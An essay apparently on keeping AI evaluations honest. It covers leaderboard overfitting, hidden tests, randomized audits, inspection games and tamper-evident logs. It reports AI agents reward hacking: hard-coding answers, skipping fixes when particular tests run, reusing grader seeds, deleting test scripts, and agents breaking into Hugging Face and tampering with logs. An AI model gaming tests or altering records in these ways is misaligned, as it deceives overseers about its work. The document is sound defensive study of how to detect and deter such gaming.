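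1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

A random list that scores 51% agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines many such small advantages. With 4,000 public labels, 400 random lists would, by a rough calculation, raise the public score to about 57%. True accuracy would still be 50%, because the answers remain random on every other item. The attacker does not need to know which items count towards the leaderboard.

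If a developer fixes *k* submissions in advance and the test has *n* items, the largest error in the scores grows roughly with √(log *k* / *n*). If each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow with √(*k* / *n*), so a hundred times as many submissions can produce ten times the error.

Dwork and colleagues explain the leak by counting the possible replies. If everything the evaluator has reported so far fits into *b* bits, the developer could have seen at most 2^*b* different sequences of replies, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^*b* times what it would be on a fresh test. An evaluator can therefore make a hidden test last longer by giving short, predictable replies.

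Blum and Hardt's *Ladder mechanism* does this for leaderboards:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden data.
2. Compare it with the team's best reported score.
3. If it is better by more than a set step, report the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

For example, with a step of one point and a best score of 70%, a submission that scores 70.4% gets the reply "70%", and one that scores 71.3% gets "71%". The random-guessing attack now reveals very little, because each improvement increases the score that the next random list must beat, and so nearly all the replies are the same. With *k* submissions, the Ladder keeps the leaderboard's error to the order of (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), and no method can do better than √(log *k* / *n*).

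Blum and Hardt also built a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size from the variation between submissions, and ran it on 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result suggests that the Ladder does no harm to honest competitors but is weak evidence of how much it helps. They also suggest that overfitting is often mild in practice because a developer who uses the hidden test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is already more or less following the Ladder.

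The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues answers a wider range of questions about a model. Its main algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The analyst asks for some average, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The program computes it on both the training data and the hidden data.
3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training result.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
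5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst can already compute the training result, so the reply in step 3 reveals only that the model has not overfitted. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't easily locate it by asking repeated questions. The number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as the number of questions that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of the number of hidden items.

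In a simulation, Dwork and colleagues created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no model could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The simulated analyst chose 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and built a model that scored over 63% on both. When the analyst could access the hidden data only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good model with Thresholdout. The simulations used looser settings than the mathematical proof requires, so its guarantee does not cover these results.

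Both methods give weak guarantees on small AI benchmarks. With 500 items and 100 submissions, the Ladder's bound, ignoring constants, allows an error of about 21 points, although the usual error would be far smaller. Extra accounts also weaken the Ladder, because each account gets its own replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) tests the Ladder against attacks on problems with numerical answers and proposes a variant that reports an estimate from a random resample of the hidden data instead of the rounded score.

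### Audit tests in schools

Schools have had this problem for decades. When a test has consequences for teachers and schools, they have reason to prepare pupils for that particular test. An *audit test* is a second test of the same subject without consequences. If scores rise on the official test but not on the audit test, the gain probably does not reflect wider learning.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district had replaced its official test after 1986. The published median maths score fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, but had returned to its earlier level by 1990.

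In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored about four academic months lower in maths than when the old test was the official one. After the researchers adjusted for the tests' different norms, the median school scored six months lower on the old test than on the current one. Five schools scored at least a year lower, and the worst scored more than three years lower.

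Other pupils took different audit tests, which helps to show where the inflation came from:

| Audit test in maths | Result compared with the official test |
|---|---|
| Parallel form: same design, different questions | Within one academic month |
| The district's former official test | 7 months lower for the same pupils |
| New test: same content, different question formats | 7 months lower |

The parallel form matters because pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Low effort should have lowered their scores on the parallel form too, but those scores barely changed. A few weeks' extra practice could have hidden a small drop, but not easily a drop of seven months. The reading results were less consistent. Pupils scored three months lower on the test with new formats, but the median pupil did about as well on the old test as on the current one.

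For whole states, researchers often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils and has few consequences for schools. Education Week (2008) reports Koretz's example of Kentucky, where fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* finds considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

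*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that state test trends were more favourable than NAEP trends by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024. That would move an average pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. Earlier studies had put the gap at 0.08. Some of this gap may not be inflation, since the tests cover somewhat different material and states can influence which pupils take theirs. NAEP is also imprecise, so only about half of the variation in its two-year state trends reflects real differences.

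Phelps (2010), in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, denies that high stakes cause score inflation. Phelps re-examined data from the late 1980s, when almost every state reported above-average scores, and found that artificial gains were, if anything, associated with the absence of high stakes. The original reports had blamed deliberate manipulation by educators. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, leaked questions cannot explain much of the inflation, because a parallel form with different questions gave nearly the same scores. But their results show preparation for one particular test, and don't prove that the stakes caused it.

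An audit test usually covers a sample of pupils, so it may show that a state's scores are inflated without showing which schools are responsible. A project described in the Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability* aimed to build audit questions into the official test itself, so that pupils in every school would answer the audit questions as well as the regular ones.

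### Held-out tests for coding agents

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared held-out tests with other ways to catch coding agents that game their tests. For each of 154 hard programming-contest problems, the researchers gave the agent a folder with the problem, some tests and the script that ran them, all of which it could read and edit. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

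The main comparison used OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all running 2025 models. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacking, mostly hard-coded answers. Three were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristics, such as solving small inputs properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Treating every hidden failure as proof of gaming would have misjudged these four.

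The hidden tests also missed three heuristic solutions from Claude Code, which passed every visible and hidden test because the problem's tests were poorly distributed. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, though, no hard-coded solution passed every test, so the hidden tests would have been enough for an evaluator who only wants to keep such solutions from earning a full score.

A language model judge that saw the problem and the agent's final code did better at finding misbehaviour. On the clearly specified problems, GPT-5 made one false alarm and had no known misses. People reviewed mainly the submissions that some method had flagged, so a hack that escaped every method would not appear in these figures.

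A third check, for changes to the test files, found five or six runs in which Gemini had deleted the test script, apparently to tidy up, and one in which it had edited the script. The hidden tests could not have revealed this interference, but none of it produced an unearned pass, because the submitted program was correct in every case.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests add little when a good judge is already in use. That may not hold for larger programs, since contest solutions are short and the paper cites other work in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench. Held-out tests also cost less to run than a judge, and persuasive wording in the agent's code can't affect their results.

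### How much the tests let through

A hidden test helps only if it covers behaviour that the visible tests miss. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how easily wrong answers can pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. For 49 tasks, Rajan asked a language model to write repairs that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model saw the bug report, the tests that a repair had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which it was told not to copy.

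Rajan counted an attack as successful only if the repair passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution when both were run on the same 6 to 12 inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, this happened on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One passing repair checked whether either of two particular test functions was running, and skipped its fix only then.

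These rates depend on what information the attacker is given and on what counts as wrong. Without the excerpt from the reference solution, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. Some differences may be harmless, because a bug can have several valid fixes. Counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report lowers the original rates to 8.2% and 21.8%.

The attacks show what the tests allow, but not how often agents exploit this. To estimate this, Rajan examined 873 repairs that had been included in a public coding agent's training data because they passed their tests. Model reviewers judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, so training had rewarded the agent for imitating wrong fixes.

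A language model can quickly write more hidden tests, but they may reject correct work. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the successful attacks, 65 of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. Another model, asked whether the new tests blocked the attacks, was wrong on about half of the verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code. A new test should therefore be used only after the reference solution has passed it and the wrong fix it is meant to catch has failed it. Rajan later followed this rule and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

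*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the extra tests after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot have fitted its work to them. An auditing model breaks the task description into separate requirements, reads the submitted code, and writes tests for any requirement the code may violate. The system keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. When the submission fails a test, a second model checks that the task description requires the behavior being tested.

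Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 of recent models' submissions that had passed the benchmarks' own tests. Of these, 34.4% failed at least one new test.

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Share that failed a new test | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
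| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

Many of these failures are surely oversights rather than gaming, but the benchmark still gave credit for work that did not meet its own requirements.

Writing tests after seeing a submission catches many more faulty submissions than writing them beforehand. SWE-ABS, an existing method, strengthens a task's tests before any agent has attempted it. On three of the benchmarks, its tests caught only 9.9% of the faulty submissions that the full audit had found. A cheaper version of TestJack, which audits a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on the rest, caught 72.4% at about 15% of the cost. However, about half of the submissions it rejected were not rejected by the full audit. Yao and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to vague task descriptions.

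On DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed a much smaller share of passing repairs as wrong, only 12 of 1,344 from the leading models (0.9%). Yet 542 of the 1,344, about 40%, behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions stated, close to the 43.5% in TestJack. The two studies used different models and submissions, but the gap seems to come mainly from which differences each counted as errors. Rajan counted a repair as wrong only if three model reviews agreed, and calls the result a lower bound. The true share of wrong repairs probably lies between 0.9% and roughly 40%.

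### A model that remembers the answer

Suppose a model was trained on the later history of a public project and memorized how the maintainers fixed a certain bug. An evaluator gives it the old, broken version in a container with no network connection or project history. The model can still reproduce the maintainers' fix.

Isolating the container cannot prevent a model from using a fix it already remembers. Adding hidden tests for the same bug doesn't help either, because the remembered fix is the maintainers' own and passes them. A benchmark is meant to predict how the model will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so recalling a fix is little evidence of that ability, though it would be fine if the only goal were to repair this one bug.

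Rajan's experiment may contain an example. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing repairs (31%) matched that solution, although it was told to write a repair that did not solve the problem. When it saw an excerpt of the solution and knew what to avoid, only 6 of 141 matched. Rajan suggests that the model may have memorised the fixes, and cites OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark. The other explanation is that when a fix is only a line or two long, the shortest code that passes the tests is often the fix itself. An evaluator could test which explanation is right by repeating the experiment on new bugs with equally short fixes, which the model could not have memorised.

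*Fresh items* solve the problem directly. If developers discover and fix a bug after a model's training has ended, its training data cannot contain the fix. The next model may train on that fix, so evaluators need a steady supply of new items. Some successors to SWE-bench therefore add tasks regularly. New items may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so a drop in score from old to new is evidence of memorisation only if the two sets are equally difficult.

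Randomly generated test items repeat if the generator always starts from the same seed, the number that determines its output. In the training data that Rajan examined, one repair detected the seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a stored table. In a benchmark of scientific tasks, an attacker that had read the grading code used the grader's fixed seed to recreate its supposedly hidden text.

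Keeping test items private slows memorisation, since unpublished items are less likely to end up in training data. But a private test can still leak through its scores, and agents may steal it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Privacy also prevents outsiders from checking the test. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests at a rate of 5% on an internal set of coding tasks, but Gabor and colleagues could not tell whether this was a share of all the tasks or only of those where the model passed the visible tests.

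Fresh tasks can still have weak tests. DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch and tests written by hand to avoid the gaps in older benchmarks, yet over 40% of the passing submissions failed TestJack's new tests.

### Flaws that both tests share

A hidden test exposes only errors that differ from those of the visible test. The two scores can be written as

visible score = quality + shared flaw + visible test's own error

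hidden score = quality + shared flaw + hidden test's own error

Subtracting the held-out score from the score on the known checks cancels out both the quality of the work and any flaw the two tests share. If the scores agree, the work may be good, or both tests may have the same blind spot.

Splitting one set of tests at random, as in EvilGenie, leaves both halves with the same gaps, although their sampling errors are separate. Claude Code's three heuristic solutions passed the hidden tests because of these shared gaps. In the school district, a parallel form of the official maths test with the same design showed almost no score inflation, while a test of the same content in other formats showed seven months of inflation. Anyone relying on the parallel form would have concluded that the gains were real.

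The flaw can also be in the scoring program, in which case new test items don't help. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and submitted them to the tasks' own graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One of them checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a submission that was missing every location of the optimum, and it would have done the same with new tables.

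## Randomized audits against false reports and skipped work

Hidden tests check an agent's finished work but not its account of how it did the work. If a coding agent reports that it checked 40 files for security flaws but opened only five, no test of the code will show this. Someone has to compare the report with what the agent did, which usually takes too long to do for every report.

A *randomized audit* is a costly, accurate inspection of cases chosen by chance. A hidden test can run on every submission and works because the agent doesn't know its contents. With an audit, the agent may know exactly what the auditor looks for, as long as it can't tell which cases the auditor will pick. This suits misreporting and skipped work, because the obvious way to prepare for an audit is to do the work and describe it truthfully.

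Choosing cases at random also lets an auditor estimate how common gaming is. If an auditor inspects 100 of 10,000 reports and finds 6 false ones, the best estimate for the whole set is 6%, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. An auditor who picks the most suspicious reports will probably catch more false ones, but the share of false reports in that sample is a poor estimate of the share among the rest.

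### When gaming stops paying

An agent that games gains *g* if nobody catches it. If an auditor does catch it, it forfeits that gain and pays a further penalty *F*. Let *a* be the share of cases that the auditor inspects and *d* the chance that an inspection detects the gaming. The auditor then catches a share *ad* of gamed cases, and the average payoff from gaming is

(1 − *ad*) × *g* − *ad* × *F* = *g* − *ad* × (*g* + *F*)

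Gaming fails to pay when this is negative, which means when

*ad* > *g* / (*g* + *F*)

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, an auditor has to catch more than 10% of gaming to deter it. An auditor who never misses anything has to inspect more than 10% of cases, and one who misses half the gaming in inspected cases has to inspect more than 20%. With a penalty of only 10, the auditor has to catch more than half of all gaming.

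| Chance that an inspection detects the gaming | Audit rate needed if *F* = 90 | Audit rate needed if *F* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Above 10% | Above 50% |
| 50% | Above 20% | No rate suffices |
| 25% | Above 40% | No rate suffices |
| 0% | No rate suffices | No rate suffices |

If there is no added penalty, an agent caught gaming the metric loses only what it gained, so it has an incentive to try unless the auditor catches every case.

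The formula also assumes that auditors never accuse honest agents. If auditors detect half of the gaming in the cases they inspect but also wrongly penalise 5% of the honest cases, the required audit rate in the example rises from 20% to about 22%, because honest agents now risk a penalty too. The agent must also know roughly how high the audit rate is, since audits it has never heard of can't deter it.

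### Why both sides end up choosing at random

Auditing also has costs, so an auditor may stop inspecting once agents behave. Game theorists study this as the *inspection game*. In the version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), an inspection costs the inspector *k* and always detects a violation if there is one, which earns the inspector a larger reward *r*.

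If the inspector always inspects, the agent behaves. The inspections then cost money and find nothing, so the inspector does better by stopping. Once the inspector stops, the agent does better by gaming, which makes inspection worthwhile again. No fixed pair of choices is stable. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning that each side acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options:

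audit rate = *g* / (*g* + *F*)

gaming rate = *k* / *r*

In the running example, the inspector audits 10% of cases. If an inspection costs 1 and catching an agent who games the metric earns 20, agents game in 5% of cases.

The penalty has no effect on the gaming rate. If *F* rises from 90 to 190, the inspector can keep agents indifferent between gaming and complying by auditing only 5% of cases, and agents still game in 5% of cases. In this model, reducing gaming requires making inspections cheaper or paying the inspector more for catching it.

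Ishikawa and Fontanari try to defend the common-sense view that penalties matter. They simulate limited numbers of inspectors and citizens who copy more successful peers, so that chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies. Crime was more likely to die out when penalties were either high or barely larger than the gain from crime, and least likely when they were intermediate. When inspectors were extremely rare, the penalty didn't matter. These results depend on people learning by imitation and may not apply well to one auditor facing one company.

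A simpler solution is for the inspector to commit to an audit rate slightly above the threshold and keep to it even when the audits find nothing. A law or a fixed budget can make this commitment binding. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) calls this approach inspector leadership and traces it to earlier work by Maschler. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, and the other side can count them as they happen. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, the other side acts legally for as long as any inspections remain.

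Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over three periods, and a caught violator loses as much as a successful one gains. By the formula in von Stengel's theorem, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused, the inspector should use it in the second period with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the last. An inspection in the first period leaves two periods in which violations are safe. An auditor with a fixed quota should therefore conceal how much of it remains, or decide on each case independently so that no one can predict later audits from earlier ones.

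### Whether to announce what the auditor will check

Sometimes the audit budget is too small to deter gaming everywhere. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares exams to police patrols and asks when it is better to tell people what will be checked.

If drivers on a 100-mile road face the same gain of 10 and penalty of 90, they slow down wherever the chance of meeting the police is above 10%. If the police can watch 15 miles and keep the location secret, that chance is 15% on any given mile, so drivers slow down along the whole road. If the police can watch only 5 miles, the chance falls to 5% and secrecy deters nobody. Announcing the 5 miles at least makes drivers slow down there.

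Lazear compares the topics in a school subject to miles of road, and exam questions to the police who patrol them. Vague exam requirements can get a pupil who learns easily to study the whole subject. A pupil who finds learning hard may decide that studying everything isn't worth the effort, and so learn nothing. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated where the desired action takes a lot of effort, which for such pupils means announcing exactly what the test requires.

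The police can also mix the two approaches. If they announce that they will patrol somewhere within a certain 40-mile stretch, the 5 miles they can cover give a 12.5% chance of detection there, and drivers slow down for all 40 miles. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with intermittent crackdowns, which are periods of unusually heavy surveillance. Police with enough officers to cover 5% of the road on average could cover 15% of it on one randomly chosen day in three. If drivers know when a crackdown is on, they slow down everywhere that day and speed on the other two days.

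An auditor of expense claims could do the same by announcing that all of this quarter's audits will concern travel. People would then report travel expenses more honestly, but the audits would not deter false claims for other expenses that quarter.

### Village roads in Indonesia

The best-known field experiment on audits, reported in Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), took place in 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a government grant of around $8,800. After the villages won the grants but before they started building, Olken told a random selection of them that the government's audit agency would certainly inspect their project. In the other villages the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%. Audits in one village might worry officials in neighboring villages, so Olken assigned whole subdistricts to one group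 or the other.

Olken needed his own measure of theft because the villages' accounts were in doubt. After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows away or settles during any honest project, so the team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost.

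In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in audited villages. This 8.5-point difference was borderline statistically significant. Including smaller works such as drains and retaining walls raised it to 9.1 points and made it somewhat more significant. One of the six estimates was only 4.8 points. Olken puts the reduction at about eight points, or roughly 30% of the original loss.

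The villages had billed for rocks, gravel and labour that never went into the road, but had barely inflated prices. The audits reduced this false billing. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough on its own, since villages that an auditor had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain because, in the deterrence condition, *a* was 100% but *d* and *F* were low. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural. Half of the villages had not kept their daily ledgers properly, and 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. Missing paperwork is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The auditors also read their findings aloud at a public meeting, which mattered most to officials who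 needed votes. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimates that the audits brought missing spending down to about 6%.

Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. On average, neither measurably changed the total amount missing. The invitations did reduce theft from wages, perhaps because workers had a personal reason to check their pay.

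Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, later found that the average had hidden something. The invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without a promised audit and none in villages with one. The likely reason is that people make less effort to watch officials when they expect a professional to do it. An organisation that introduces audits may therefore lose some of the informal checking it already had, and should subtract this from the benefit. (Officials who expected an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not examine.)

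### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

All of this assumes that auditors report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the factory's business. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the state's regulator to see what would happen if auditors no longer depended on the factories they audited.

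Late in the second year, independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a sample of factories still under the usual system. The auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, and 73% of all their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found that 59% of factories exceeded it. Some auditors had probably never taken the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (around $480) on average for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

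The trial covered 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, it changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without telling anyone in advance which ones.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

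Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories in the trial, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better auditors. The factories in the trial also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories about six months after the last audits. The reductions were largest at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

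Some false reporting continued. In the trial, 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same group of factories. Auditors also still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters for the day.

The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of the random rechecks. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Rechecks give an auditor little reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still attracts customers, and higher pay achieves little if nobody checks the work. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. I expect the scheme would work much less well if it kept the rechecks but let factories choose their auditors.

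### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil has the longest record of random audits. Since 2003 the federal government has drawn towns in a public lottery held alongside the national lottery, and audited how they spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, count 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. For each town, the central office picks spending projects at random and sends 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks. The auditors can't choose other projects to inspect, so they have less opportunity to act on favours or grudges. Manheim similarly argues that, with metrics, fixing the random procedure in advance reduces worries about corruption among those who apply it.

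Some towns were drawn more than once, so Avis and colleagues could compare towns facing a second audit with towns facing their first. Corruption was about 8% lower in the towns that had been audited before. This is a little surprising, because an earlier audit doesn't change a town's chance in the next lottery. Avis and colleagues favour the explanation that mayors don't know how many lotteries there will be, and an audit makes them take the risk more seriously. News of other towns' audits had a similar effect. In places with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%.

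An earlier audit also raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, by 20%. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption, though that figure depends on their model of how mayors and voters behave. The audits did not reduce mere mismanagement, because the threat of punishment can deter officials from stealing but doesn't make them more competent.

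The effects of audits don't always last. Avis and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico, where audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement faded in later rounds. They point out that Brazilian politicians can't foresee a random audit.

Litschig and Zamboni (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested a moderate increase in audit risk, whereas Olken compared a 4% risk with certainty. In May 2009 the Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points. The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about 10 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that health services improved or that fewer ineligible people received cash transfers. The threat may have worked on purchasing because purchases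 leave invoices and bids for auditors to examine.

Audits also put officials other than mayors at risk. *Audits and Bureaucratic Corruption* follows the careers of 1.1 million members of municipal cabinets over 15 years of these audits and finds that audits led to more of them losing or leaving their posts. The dismissals were concentrated under mayors who could not run again, who seem to have been cleaning up their administrations before they left office.

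### What an AI agent has to lose

There is little direct evidence on whether random audits deter AI agents from gaming. The 2025 and 2026 studies described so far either checked samples of finished work, as Yang and colleagues did, or monitored every attempt, as the Qwen Team did in training. None varied the chance of an audit to see whether agents then gamed less. The case for auditing AI agents therefore depends on how well the reasoning about officials and factories applies to them.

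In reinforcement learning, the penalty is a lower reward. Suppose a pass earns 1, an honest attempt passes with probability *s*, and a gamed attempt always passes unless an audit catches it, in which case the reward is −*P*. Honest work then earns more on average when

*ad* > (1 − *s*) / (1 + *P*)

If a caught agent loses its reward but faces no further penalty, *P* is zero. On a task the agent can solve honestly 90% of the time, audits then have to catch more than 10% of gaming. On a task it can solve only 5% of the time, they have to catch more than 95%, though a penalty of 9 would lower that threshold to 9.5%. Gui found that agents tended to start looking for stored answers when they got stuck, so audits probably matter most on hard tasks.

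Large penalties for rare events make a poor training signal, however. Suppose audits catch 1% of gaming, an uncaught gamed attempt earns 1, and the agent has almost no chance of solving the task honestly. The penalty has to be 99 for gaming to earn no more on average than honest work, which earns about zero. The reward for a gamed attempt then has a standard deviation of about 10, so it takes roughly 10,000 gamed attempts to estimate the average to within a standard error of 0.1. Until the first catch, training rewards every gamed attempt. Many training methods also cap or rescale rewards, which weakens a penalty of this size.

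The Javanese officials stole less after reading a letter about the audits, before most of them had met an auditor. Training uses only the rewards a model has received, so an audit that could have happened but didn't has no effect on it. A model may well respond if a developer mentions audits in its instructions, but developers would need to test this. Rare audits may be more useful for measuring how often a model games, or for labelling examples to build a monitor cheap enough to check every attempt, although training the model against an imperfect monitor causes other problems.

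After training, it is less clear what would penalize a model. A company can fine a contractor or end the contract. It can also withdraw a model, but this is a deterrent only if the prospect of withdrawal affects the model's behavior. Even if it doesn't, the audit is useful because people can correct the faulty work and stop relying on the model for similar tasks.

### Many copies of one agent

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If 1,000 copies each game a metric once and an accurate auditor inspects a random 1% of their work, the chance that the auditor catches none of them is about 1 in 23,000. Because the copies share the same weights, catching one is much stronger evidence about the rest than catching one dishonest accountant is about the other accountants in a firm.

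If auditors only cancel the attempts they catch, a group of copies can succeed even when most of its attempts fail. Even when auditors stop half of all attempts, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten copies trying to steal the same answer will succeed, and that copy may be able to pass the answer to the others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face shared discoveries in this way. A confirmed case of gaming should therefore lead to a review of the other copies' work, and perhaps a pause for all of them.

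Auditor independence also matters for AI systems. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, and random assignment with payment from a common fund could help for the same reasons. When the auditor is a language model, pay is irrelevant, but rechecking its verdicts still matters. Rajan, for example, ran the code and found that a model's verdicts on new coding tests were unreliable.

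If the auditor chooses which cases to inspect only after agents submit their work, nothing in the task can reveal which ones will be checked, so an agent that recognises tests gains no advantage. Gujarat's factories could prepare because they knew the date of the visit. Auditing after submission works only if the records of what the agent did survive unaltered.

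## Tamper-evident logs against altered records

An agent that has gamed a measure may also alter the record of how it did so. For example, a coding agent that copied the reference solution could delete the log entry that shows it opening the answer file. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face incident. A *tamper-evident log* lets a reader detect any later change. It preserves the evidence an auditor needs to find false reports, copied answers and interference with the evaluator, but it doesn't stop an agent from gaming the measure.

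Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest. The keeper must be able to prove that a particular entry is still there and that the current log agrees with what readers saw earlier.

### From a hash to a proof

The hashes that reveal changes to a scoring script can also protect a log. A cryptographic hash is typically 32 bytes long, however long the data is, and nobody has a practical way to find two different inputs with the same one. Suppose a coding agent's log has four entries:

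1. Opened the bug report.
2. Read the grader's answer file.
3. Edited the code.
4. Ran the tests.

In a *hash chain*, each hash also covers the previous hash. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the chain begins

hash 1 = H(entry 1)

hash 2 = H(hash 1 ‖ entry 2)

and continues in the same way to hash 4. If the agent changes entry 2 to "Read the documentation", hashes 2, 3 and 4 all change, so anyone who saved hash 4 can detect the edit. The drawback is that checking an early entry means recomputing the chain from there to the end, which in a log of a million entries can take nearly a million steps.

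A *Merkle tree* shortens the check by combining hashes in pairs. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the hashes of the four entries. Then

*ab* = H(*a* ‖ *b*)

*cd* = H(*c* ‖ *d*)

root = H(*ab* ‖ *cd*)

The keeper uses a private key to sign the root and the number of entries, and gives this *signed root* to readers. The signature prevents the keeper from later denying that the log had this root.

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the keeper sends the reader entry 2 and the hashes *a* and *cd*. The reader computes *b* from the entry, *ab* from *a* and *b*, and the root from *ab* and *cd*. If the result matches the signed root, the log contains entry 2 exactly as shown. This *inclusion proof* reveals nothing readable about the other three entries, which may be confidential.

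Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. Four entries need two hashes, and a million need 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.
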